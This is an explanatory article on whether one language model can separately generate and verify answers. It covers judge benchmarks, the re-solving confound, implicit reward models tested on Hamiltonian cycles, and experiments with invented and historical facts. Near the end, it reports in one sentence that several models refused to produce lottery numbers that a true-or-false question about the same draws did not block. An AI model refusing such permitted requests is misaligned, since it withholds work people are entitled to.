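# Can one language model both produce answers and judge them? Evidence on separating generation from verification in a shared policy

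## One model, two jobs: what it would mean to separate them

A large language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Researchers who train models by reward call such a model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

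One policy can both produce answers to problems (generation) and judge whether a given answer is correct (verification). When a model judges its own answers, this is called self-verification. Developers use it to filter answers before a user sees them, to supply the reward in further training, and to stop work on a problem once the model judges its answer correct. All three uses assume that judging adds something that answering did not already contain. If the two are really one ability measured in two ways, the verdicts will tend to be wrong on the same problems as the answers, which is where a correct verdict would be useful.

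### A sum and a verdict on it

In September 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT answered the question "what is 7+8?" with 15. A user who then asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false got the reply "False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, reported the pair, and it is small enough to write out in full:

p(answer | problem) = the probability of "15", given "What is 7+8?"

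p(verdict | problem, answer) = the probability of "False", given "7+8=15, True or False?"

The same weights, the numbers set by training, compute both probabilities. Only the text to the right of the bar differs. The model has no separate judging mode. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from tokens that somebody else supplied, so it reads its own answer as it would any other text.

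Someone who is 95% sure that the sum of 7 and 8 is 15 should be about 95% sure that "7+8=15" is true. Nothing in a language model enforces this, because the two probabilities concern different tokens after different texts, and ordinary training doesn't require them to match. The model's answer and verdict can therefore disagree, as they did for ChatGPT. But both jobs can use every weight, so learning arithmetic for one probably helps the other at least a little. How separate the two jobs are is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how separation is defined.

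### Three senses of "separate"

In the weakest sense, the two jobs are separate if the model scores higher at one than at the other. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses to hard questions, with one correct and one incorrect response in each pair. They asked various models to pick the correct response, and asked some of the same models to solve the questions directly. Overall, GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, but its two scores were far apart in individual subjects. In mathematics, it judged 75% of the pairs correctly and solved 59% of the problems. In coding, it judged 60% correctly and solved 74%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64% correctly and solved 88%.

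This difference is real, and it even changes direction with the subject, but it is weak evidence of separate abilities because almost any two tests will give different scores. Picking one response out of two and writing a working program make different demands, and guessing scores 50% on the first and close to nothing on the second. A student who does better on multiple choice than on essays has not shown two separate kinds of historical knowledge.

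A more demanding sense is separate trainability. An experimenter trains the model on one job only and measures both jobs before and after. Each test is compared with itself, so the tests' floors no longer matter. If training on answers improves the answers without changing the verdicts, then at least the score for answering can rise while the score for judging stays the same.

In the remaining sense, the two abilities are separate if they rely on different internal components. Two abilities could be separately trainable without being separate in this sense, because training could teach the same components to behave differently after two kinds of prompt. Even if the abilities do rely on different components, they may not be separately trainable, since a training update reaches all the weights at once and could change both sets of components together.

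Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Within each layer, several attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current one, and each head has its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it uses. A feed-forward block then transforms each vector separately. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector at the final token. So when ChatGPT produced "False", it computed that word's probability from a hidden state that already included information about the 7, the 8 and the 15, copied there by attention heads.

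Researchers have two basic tools for studying this machinery. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers turn to ablation. They switch off a component, for instance by replacing an attention head's output with zeros, and record which behaviour is lost.

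### Double dissociation

If training on answers alone harms a model's verdicts, or switching off an attention head ruins the verdicts but spares the answers, that is not quite enough to show that answering and judging are separate abilities. Both jobs might draw on one ability, with judging needing more of it. Any mild damage to that ability would then show up in the verdicts first, and the answers would look untouched.

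The standard remedy comes from neuropsychology, the study of what people lose when parts of the brain are damaged. Some stroke patients speak haltingly but still understand much of what they hear, while others speak fluently but understand little. Together, the two kinds of patient are stronger evidence that speaking and understanding are separable than either kind is alone. For language models, a double dissociation is a pair of results in which one intervention harms answering but not judging, and another does the reverse.

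Two interventions, one that harms only answering and one that harms only judging, can together rule out a single shared ability, which neither result can do alone. Suppose both jobs draw on one ability, and neither score falls as that ability rises. Then both interventions must have lowered the ability, and one must have lowered it at least as far as the other. If that was the one that harmed answering, it should have lowered the judging score at least as much as the other intervention did, but it left judging unchanged. The same contradiction arises if it was the one that harmed judging. The argument also works with gains in place of losses, for training that improves one score and leaves the other level, which is the more common experiment.

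However, a change in output format can look like a lost ability. A model trained only on writing solutions may respond to a request for a verdict with another solution. The marking script then finds no "True" or "False" and records a collapse in judging, although the model has only stopped giving one-word replies. A convincing double dissociation therefore needs a check that the model lost the ability itself, not just the answer format the test requires.

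### Intervening by reward

Many of the relevant interventions are forms of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method needs an answer key, which is an outside rule or reference solution that labels each output right or wrong. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out the usual form. The policy samples an answer y to a problem, and the reward r(y) is 1 if the key approves it and 0 if not. Each update then moves the weights in the direction that makes y more likely, multiplied by a number called the advantage:

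A(y) = r(y) − average reward on that problem

An answer that beats the model's own average has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. An answer below the average becomes less likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used variant. It estimates the average reward from a group of answers that the model samples for the same problem, and usually divides the difference between each reward and that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so before the division each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

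The same training method works whether the output is an answer or a verdict. An experimenter can have the model read a candidate answer, sample the verdict "correct" or "incorrect", and reward verdicts that match the key. Experimenters can therefore reward answering, judging, or both, and measure each afterwards. The choice of reward alone cannot confine an update to one job, because every update changes the weights that both jobs share, so the results of such experiments are hard to predict.

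### Scoring a judge

Accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a judge is. Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. A judge that accepts every answer is right 60% of the time but is useless. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the true acceptance rate, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts. It also uses precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

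If the judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, its true acceptance rate is 0.9, its false acceptance rate is 0.5, and its precision is 54 out of 74, or 73%. A user who reads only the accepted answers therefore gets 73% correct answers, compared with 60% without the judge. Lu and colleagues call this difference verifier gain. Precision exceeds the unfiltered accuracy exactly when the true acceptance rate exceeds the false acceptance rate, so even a quite lenient judge can help.

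The generation-verification gap puts the same idea into a more general form. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, who found that a relative version of the quantity grows with the computation spent on a model's initial training, define it for a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average quality of the generator's answers, which for right-or-wrong problems is its accuracy. û_g is the score the verifier gives an answer, and w turns that score into a weight. f[w(û_g)] is the generator after reweighting, which multiplies the probability of each possible answer to a problem by its weight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, which amounts to sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how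 much that model gains from its own judgment.

The definition rescales probabilities separately for each problem. A judge that merely recognises easy problems, and gives every answer to the same problem the same positive score, therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged and has a gap of zero. Precision pooled over many problems would instead credit such a judge for accepting answers to easy problems.

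Some papers use "generation-verification gap" for a different quantity, the amount by which verification accuracy exceeds generation accuracy. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses the term this way, but its formal definition subtracts the score that a judge would get by always giving the likelier verdict. It also distinguishes gaps by subject matter. With facts, the contrast is between recalling a name and recognising it on a list; with computation, between finding a solution and checking one; and with matters of taste, between making something beautiful and recognising beauty. There is no reason to expect one mechanism to explain all three. The two definitions of the gap can also give different results. A model might classify other people's true and false statements very well and still gain nothing from filtering its own answers, because it finds its own errors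 convincing.

### When the judge solves the problem again

A difficulty with nearly every measurement of verification is that a judge can reach its verdicts by generating answers itself. It can work a problem out from scratch and accept the candidate answer if the two results match, in which case it has done no checking beyond that comparison.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this into a model that they call the latent solver. Let the judge solve a problem correctly with probability c, and let there be k possible answers. Assume that the judge's solution is independent of the candidate, and that its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong answers. Then:

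true acceptance rate = c

false acceptance rate = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving any question on a multiple-choice test with four options. It answers each question, then judges its answer by solving the question again. It accepts 60% of its correct answers and only about 13% of its wrong ones, so 87% of the answers it accepts are correct. Filtering raises accuracy by 27 points, even though the model uses the same ability to answer and to judge. A positive gap, even a large one, therefore does not prove that a model has a separate ability to judge.

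The example's assumption of independence is generous, because models repeat their own mistakes, and a judge that reaches the same wrong answer as the candidate will accept it. Chen and colleagues show that once the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it solves problems correctly, its verdicts are no better than chance. With re-solving, the gap can therefore range from large, when the second attempt is independent of the first, to zero, when it repeats the first.

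Evidence on whether actual judges behave like latent solvers comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared how often a judge solved problems unaided with how well its scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They measured separation as the probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, with 0.5 as chance. On five-option research mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet solved 27%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and its separation was 0.49 for answers to the same question. On factual questions, it solved 57% and its separation was 0.74. The factual figure was 0.86 when the comparison also included answers to different questions, and the excess came from the judge's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. Four judges from other developers showed the same broad pattern.

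On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the smaller Claude Haiku reached 0.79 as a judge, above the ceiling of 0.69 implied by its solving rate. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The restricted comparison was not possible on that set, so question difficulty may have inflated the figure. Or the candidate's written reasoning may have helped the judge reach a conclusion it would not have reached alone. If the second explanation is right, reading an answer helps the judge in a way that solving the question does not, and it would be worth measuring how much.

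The confound also affects how the *JudgeBench* scores should be interpreted. The judging prompt in that comparison had the model write its own reference answer before considering the two responses. GPT-4o scored 57% with this prompt and 51% with a plain one. But a judge that solves the problem first and then compares the responses should score about as well at judging as at solving, and overall Tan and colleagues found that it did. The large differences in mathematics and coding are harder to explain this way.

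Some experimenters try to forbid re-solving. A grading prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026), a paper on verifiers for reasoning problems, tells the judge to inspect the given solution step by step and "do not re-solve" beyond a trivial local derivation. This is a reasonable precaution, but it can't guarantee much. Another option is to require an immediate verdict, with no written reasoning before it. The judge then can't redo a long problem in writing, but it can still work out 7+8 within its layers before it emits a token. Immediate and reasoned verdicts may also draw on different abilities, since Song and colleagues tried both methods on the same answers and found that the scores generally correlated weakly.

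The cleaner way to separate judging from answering is to choose problems where checking an answer uses a different method from solving the problem. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their model, giving as examples checking the units, a boundary condition, or one step of a proof in the candidate answer. If a language model almost never solves a certain kind of problem but can still tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, it cannot be doing so by solving the problem again.

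### History: the work of 2022 and 2023

A handful of papers shaped this question, and their findings appeared to conflict. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed models their own answers, asked whether each was true or false, and measured the probability the models assigned to "True". For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above one half were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. They took this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. On short-answer tasks, the models did better still when the prompt included several more of their own attempts at the question. The confound described above applies here, because the extra attempts give the judge fresh solutions to compare. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*,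 asked models to review their answers and try again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 75.8% to 41.8% on a test of common sense. When the experimenters used the correct labels to decide when to stop, the scores rose to 84.3% and 89.7%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. However, their procedure combines a judgment with a second attempt, and they suspected that asking for a review encouraged the models to change good answers.

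West and colleagues, in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), argued that models can produce what they do not understand. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both beat people at writing responses but did worse than people at selecting the right response from a list. The paper's claim is that a person who writes this well would select better. A model can fit that description and still select more accurately than it writes, so the result is little evidence of whether it has one ability or two. Li and colleagues dropped the human comparison and measured how often a model's answers and verdicts agreed, using questions arranged so that a model could not score well by approving everything. GPT-4's answers and verdicts agreed 76% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. They then trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on the cases where its answers and verdicts agreed. Agreement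 rose from 60% to 93%, and both the answers and the verdicts became more accurate. But the training covered both jobs at once, so it does not show whether either would have improved without the other. These papers established a difference in strength, under four different measures. None of them reported a pair of interventions that moved answering and judging in opposite directions, or a component whose removal eliminated one ability and left the other.

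## A model that recognises Hamiltonian cycles it cannot produce

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges between some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. It is easy to check a proposed trip through ten vertices by confirming that it lists each vertex once and that the graph has all ten edges, including the one from the last vertex back to the first. Finding a trip is harder, because ten vertices allow 181,440 different round trips and perhaps only one of them uses only edges that the graph has. A computer can try them all at this size, but nobody knows a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. Such a method would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

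Hamiltonian cycles are useful for separating judging from answering because checking a cycle doesn't involve finding one. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other lists of vertices. It did so almost perfectly but failed to write a single cycle. They also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen.

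### The implicit reward

The judge in this experiment does not write "True" or "False". It is a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, usually so that developers can train another model to earn high scores. The explicit kind has an extra output head: it multiplies the hidden state at the end of the answer by a learned vector, and the result is a single number. The implicit kind has no extra parts. Its score comes from the probabilities that a language model already assigns to text:

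r(x, y) = β · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of writing the whole answer y to the problem x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before training. β is a positive multiplier that the experimenter chooses. An answer scores β ln 2 if training doubles its probability, and zero if training doesn't change it.

The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to train a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Training lowers the quantity

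−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters.

Implicit reward models often rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues set out to disprove a natural explanation for this gap, which is that an implicit model has to learn to solve problems as well as judge answers, while an explicit model only has to recognise solutions. The explanation seems plausible because raising an implicit model's score for a right answer means raising its probability of writing that answer.

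### A theorem about ratios

A reward model is a verifier with margin δ if, on every problem, it scores every right answer at least δ above every wrong one. According to the theorem, an implicit reward model can meet this condition even if training multiplies the total probability of right answers by at most exp(δ/β).

The proof constructs such a model. Take the starting probabilities, multiply those of the right answers by exp(δ/β), and leave the wrong answers alone. The probabilities now sum to some number Z greater than 1, so divide all of them by Z. Then:

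score of a right answer = δ − β ln Z

score of a wrong answer = −β ln Z

The two differ by exactly δ, as required. Dividing by Z only lowers probabilities, so no right answer's probability increases by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

Suppose a problem has one right answer, which the starting model writes with probability 10⁻²⁰, and β is 1. Training doubles this probability to 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The wrong answers together lose 10⁻²⁰, so their ratios stay almost exactly at 1 and their scores almost exactly at 0. The right answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69, so the judge ranks it above every wrong answer. But the model would need 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average to write it, which would take about 1.6 million years at a million attempts per second.

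Razin and colleagues extend the argument to problems of growing size. They call a model an efficient generator if its probability of giving a right answer shrinks no faster than polynomially as the problem gets longer, so that a manageable number of samples will usually include a right answer. Multiplying that probability by a constant cannot make an inefficient generator efficient. An inefficient generator can therefore become a verifier, with any margin, and still be an inefficient generator.

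The constant can be enormous, though. In the experiment described below, β was 0.01, so a margin of 0.69 corresponds to a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. That would raise the probability of the right answer in the example from 10⁻²⁰ to nearly 1. Any method of getting that margin over every wrong answer at once must raise the odds of a right answer by at least the same factor. So for a problem of a given size, the theorem separates producing answers from judging them only if the margin is small enough relative to β. This is less of a restriction than it sounds, because reward models are usually measured by how often they rank the better answer first, and any positive margin is enough for that.

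A more basic limit is that the proof assumes the right answers are already known. It shows that a suitable set of probabilities exists, but not whether training would find it. Training may also widen the margin by making wrong answers less likely, and it can make the right answer less likely at the same time, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on one prompt at a time to prefer "Yes" to "No". On average, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 during training, while other spellings of the word became more likely. The loss still went down because the probability of "No" fell by a larger factor.

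### Pythia-1B and the ten-vertex graphs

Razin and colleagues generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs with ten vertices each. They started each graph with a random Hamiltonian cycle, then added each remaining possible edge with probability 0.2. Each graph came with two lists of its vertices, one forming a Hamiltonian cycle and one not. They trained Pythia-1B, an openly available language model with about a billion parameters, as an implicit judge on these pairs. For comparison, they separately trained it as an explicit judge on the same pairs with the same loss.

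Both judges ranked every training pair correctly. On the test graphs, where guessing would give 50%, the explicit judge was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit judge 99.3%, averaged over three training runs. When the implicit judge then wrote one answer for each of the 1,200 graphs, none of the answers was a Hamiltonian cycle. The results were much the same with other graph sizes, edge densities, learning rates and values of β.

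The judge probably did not re-solve the problems, because that would require finding Hamiltonian cycles, which the model cannot do. Even if it could, it would often reject correct lists that differed from its own answer, since some graphs contain more than one cycle.

Zero successes in 1,200 attempts is consistent with a success rate far above the 10⁻²⁰ of the example. A model that succeeded once in 400 attempts on average would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 1,200. Some of the failures may also be due to format, because the graphs used a special notation and the model was trained only on comparing pairs, not on writing lists of vertices.

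The judging task may also have been easier than a full check. The graphs in this experiment have, on average, 17 of the 45 possible edges. If the wrong lists were random orderings, about six of their ten steps would join vertices that share no edge, and spotting a couple of these would be enough to rank the pair. A harder test would use wrong lists with a single missing edge. Even if the model learned only a partial check, it did so without learning to produce cycles at a detectable rate.

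### Why implicit judges generalise worse

If implicit judges don't suffer from having to learn generation, something else must explain their lower accuracy. Razin and colleagues argue that they rely too heavily on the particular words in an answer. The argument starts from a single training step on one pair of answers and asks how it changes the score of some new answer. For an explicit judge with fixed hidden states, the change is

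change in score = (a positive number) × h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where the h's are the hidden states at the end of the new answer, the better answer and the worse answer. The new answer gains if its hidden state points more towards the better answer's than the worse one's. Because hidden states tend to encode meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer usually gains too, even if it shares no words with the original.

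For an implicit judge, the corresponding formula contains extra coefficients that depend on whether the tokens match and can be negative. Raising the probability of "yes" can lower the probability of "certainly", even where the two words would mean the same thing. In the simplest case, with one-token answers and fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit judge does no better than chance on answers whose tokens were absent from training. Each token has its own row of weights in the model's output matrix, and training doesn't change the rows for absent tokens.

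A test of this used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The better answers expressed agreement in stock phrases such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the worse ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of judge ranked the original phrases perfectly. When the phrases changed to ones like "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit judges still scored 100%, while the implicit judges scored about 2%, preferring the worse answer nearly every time. With only four phrases on each side, a judge can easily memorise the wording, so the test is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect usually is.

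The results were less one-sided on more ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained judges from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either chat or mathematics. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind of judge ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
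| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Most of these results fit the account. Explicit judges do better when the subject stays the same and the wording changes, most strikingly on the second mathematics collection. The account does not explain why implicit judges trained on chat did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. They tested two other possible causes of the gap on chat data. The gap changed little when they let the explicit judge use the hidden states of every token in the answer, as an implicit judge does, or when they removed π_ref from the implicit score.

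Later work has found weaknesses too. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, an implicit judge built on Llama 3.1 averaged 55.4, against 64.7 for an explicit judge built on the same family, though the two were trained differently. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains that training fits the score of the complete answer to its correctness, so the running total for an unfinished answer may not be meaningful.

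### A score that the model does not output

The cycle experiment is one half of a double dissociation. Training on comparisons raised judging accuracy to 99.3% but left the model apparently unable to produce answers, based on 1,200 samples.

However, the judging in this experiment takes place partly outside the model. Someone has to run both the trained and the original weights on the same answer and compare the probabilities. When the trained model runs by itself, it has no access to the original's probabilities, and its own may not be enough. In the example with the 10⁻²⁰ answer, a wrong answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would look far better than the right one, so telling them apart requires the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

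The model also can't in practice use the score to improve its results by filtering its own answers. Its generation-verification gap in that example is almost 1, the largest possible, because keeping only the accepted answers leaves only right ones. But achieving that gain would take the same 5 × 10¹⁹ samples, so the score is useful only if the candidates come from another source.

Razin and colleagues also trained a third kind of judge that is closer to self-verification. It reads the problem, the answer and then the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". On chat data, these judges were about as robust to rewording as the explicit ones. But their training rewarded the verdicts directly, and the reported tests do not include the Hamiltonian cycles, so it is unknown whether the implicit judge of cycles would have given correct verdicts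 if asked.

There is some reason to doubt that a model's judgments draw on the probabilities it uses to generate text. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared two ways of getting a grammatical judgment from 21 open models. The first checked which of two nearly identical sentences the model gave the higher probability. The second asked the model, for instance, which was the better English sentence. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's verdicts matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one trained from a different random seed.

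Grammar is very different from graph problems, and none of these models was trained on the comparisons in question. But their verdicts did not appear to be based on their own probabilities. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate by probability, while larger ones were more accurate when asked for a verdict. Pythia-1B is far below that size, so a correct ranking in its probabilities is weak evidence that it would give a correct verdict in words.

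## Invented facts: recognition comes before recall and outlasts it

Anyone who can read a graph can check a Hamiltonian cycle by looking up its edges, but a statement of fact usually contains no evidence to check. A model with no other source has to judge "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from memory, which it would also use to name the capital. Answering factual questions and judging the answers could therefore quite plausibly be one ability.

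Davidson and colleagues, in *The Future of Facts*, trace the gaps in computation, facts and taste to different sources. A computational gap, as in the graph problems, comes from the problem itself and does not depend on the training data. A factual gap comes from the training data, particularly from how often a fact appears in it, and researchers can measure it with an answer key. An aesthetic gap is harder to measure because people disagree about what the key should be. Davidson and colleagues suggest that *The Generative AI Paradox*, which compared models with people at writing and selecting responses, tested a different kind of task from factual memory.

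### 150 facts that no model had read

Nobody knows exactly how often a given real fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore had a language model invent 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, religion, science, medicine, society and societal bias. One invented fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact came in ten paraphrases, which made 1,500 training sentences. The team trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

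The training sentences were all plain statements, with no questions, answers or verdicts. The models could already follow instructions, but they got no practice at answering questions about the new facts or judging answers about them. Any difference between the two tasks therefore can't come from more practice at one of them during this training.

The two scores are

generation accuracy: U_G = correct answers / all questions

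balanced verification accuracy: U_V = ½ [ U_V(✓) + U_V(×) ]

where U_V(✓) is the share of true statements that the model accepts and U_V(×) is the share of false statements that it rejects. A model that accepts everything scores one half. For the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues also put each verification question in two ways, asking whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a habit of replying "True" would not help.

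The false statements were fairly easy, though. Each paired an invented answer with something real, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. The paper left out wrong pairings of two invented names, on the grounds that these have no well-defined answer. A model could therefore pass by accepting any pairing of two invented names, without remembering which drug cures which disease. It would need to remember that to produce the answer "Hoibalbali".

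### Learning, forgetting and replacing

Verification accuracy rose before generation accuracy in all four families, at both sizes, and in nearly every category of fact. With more passes over the sentences, generation accuracy mostly caught up, except in Phi-4 Mini, where the gap remained. This convergence may explain why Song and colleagues found that factual tasks gain little from verification. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had already been trained on those facts often enough to recall them.

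Recognition's early lead over recall is hard to explain by the judge solving the question again. The judging prompt called for reasoning before the verdict, so a model could have recalled the cure and compared it with the candidate answer. But a judge that did only this would accept right answers no more often than it could produce them.

To test forgetting, Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of real facts from a Wikipedia-based collection. The models lost the ability to produce the invented answers, but their ability to verify them declined less and then levelled off.

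However, an apparent loss of recall after further training can be a change in answer style. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions and then tested it on general trivia. On facts tested both ways, its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on open questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions. They examined 300 of the lost answers and found that 77.3% were failures of format or length. Putting four examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300.

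The experiment with invented facts is less exposed to this problem. Its later training used plain statements and did not teach a new style of answer. The marking script only checked whether the model's answer contained the right name, and Davidson and colleagues chose training settings that kept most replies in the required format.

In a final experiment, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on sentences that gave a new answer to an old question. The models learned to produce the new answer, but when asked to verify, they could accept both the new answer and the old one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

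They used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, to look for the same state in commercial models. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks. This is weaker evidence than the invented facts give, because a song from a neighbouring week is the correct answer for that week, and the models may have confused the dates.

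### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested three sizes each of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on three kinds of records from 2002 onwards: S&P 500 share index closing values, NBA basketball final scores and Mega Millions lottery winning numbers. They expected the index to have had the most press coverage and the lottery the least. To create false statements that were close to the truth, they changed the index values by up to 2%, the basketball scores by one to ten points, and two of the five main lottery numbers.

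On average across the three subjects, GPT 5.4 produced the right answer 45% of the time and had a balanced verification accuracy of 73%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 65% and 83%. The reported differences look large partly because they leave out the correction for guessing in the paper's formal definition.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much guessing could matter. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts completely. For the rest it knows nothing, and accepts any statement with probability g, whether it is true or false. Then

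true acceptance rate = k + (1 − k)g

false acceptance rate = (1 − k)g

The difference between them is k, whatever the value of g. This model can also produce k of the answers. So if recall and recognition draw on the same all-or-nothing memory, the first and last columns of this table should match:

| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts true statements | Accepts false statements | Difference in acceptance |
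|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 46 points |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 25 points |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | −22 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 65 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 64 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 34 points |

For four of the six models, recognition and recall match to within two points. These averages show no sign that the models recognise more than they can recall. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap widens in smaller models, but this finding also depends on the uncorrected figures. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap in its family, 39 points, but it accepted false statements more often than true ones.

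Averaging across subjects can hide a gap between recognition and recall in one subject if the model guesses poorly in another. On basketball games from 2013, GPT 5.4 produced half the scores, accepted 80% of the true ones and accepted 12% of the false ones. The 68-point difference in acceptance is well above the 50% of scores it produced, though with a sample of about 50 games, chance could have contributed. A model that remembers only who won could also produce such a difference, because it can reject some false scores without being able to give the right one.

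The models also treated the two kinds of question differently for reasons unrelated to memory. Several refused to produce lottery numbers, which counted as failures, but none refused a true-or-false question. When asked whether the numbers given for a 2002 draw were correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed that they were, reasoning that statements in such prompts often match the dataset they come from.

### One strength and a threshold

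Davidson and colleagues conclude that generation and verification of facts are distinct capabilities. A simpler account, proposed here, needs only one memory, in which each possible answer to a question has a single strength between 0 and 1. The model answers with the strongest candidate and, when judging, accepts any answer whose strength is above a threshold, say 0.5.

| Stage | Right answer | Strongest other answer | Model produces | Model accepts |
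|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in learning | 0.6 | 0.7 | The wrong answer | Both |
| Well learned | 0.9 | 0.4 | The right answer | The right answer only |
| After training on other facts | 0.6 | 0.7 | The wrong answer | Both |
| After the fact changes | 0.9 (new) | 0.6 (old) | The new answer | Both |

This reproduces all three findings. The model accepts any answer that passes the threshold, but produces only the one that beats every rival. An answer can therefore become acceptable before the model produces it and stay acceptable after the model stops producing it. The same rule explains replaced facts, because the new answer can overtake the old one without pushing it below 0.5.

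The account is consistent with these results but doesn't predict them. If the threshold were 0.8, the model would produce a right answer with strength 0.75 over a rival at 0.7, then reject it. Recognition comes first only if the threshold is below the strength of the strongest wrong answer. It is also a little hard to explain why verification levelled off while the models' loss on the original sentences kept rising. If rising loss means falling strength, more and more answers should have dropped below the threshold. But that loss covers every word in a sentence, so some of the rise may be unrelated to the answer.

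Results from commercial models provide some independent support for the threshold explanation. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 mini from low to medium, its acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for true statements and from 46% to 57% for false ones, while its generation accuracy only went from 30% to 31%. A lower threshold would have roughly this effect. In Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, both acceptance rates fell and generation accuracy again stayed level, as if the threshold had risen.

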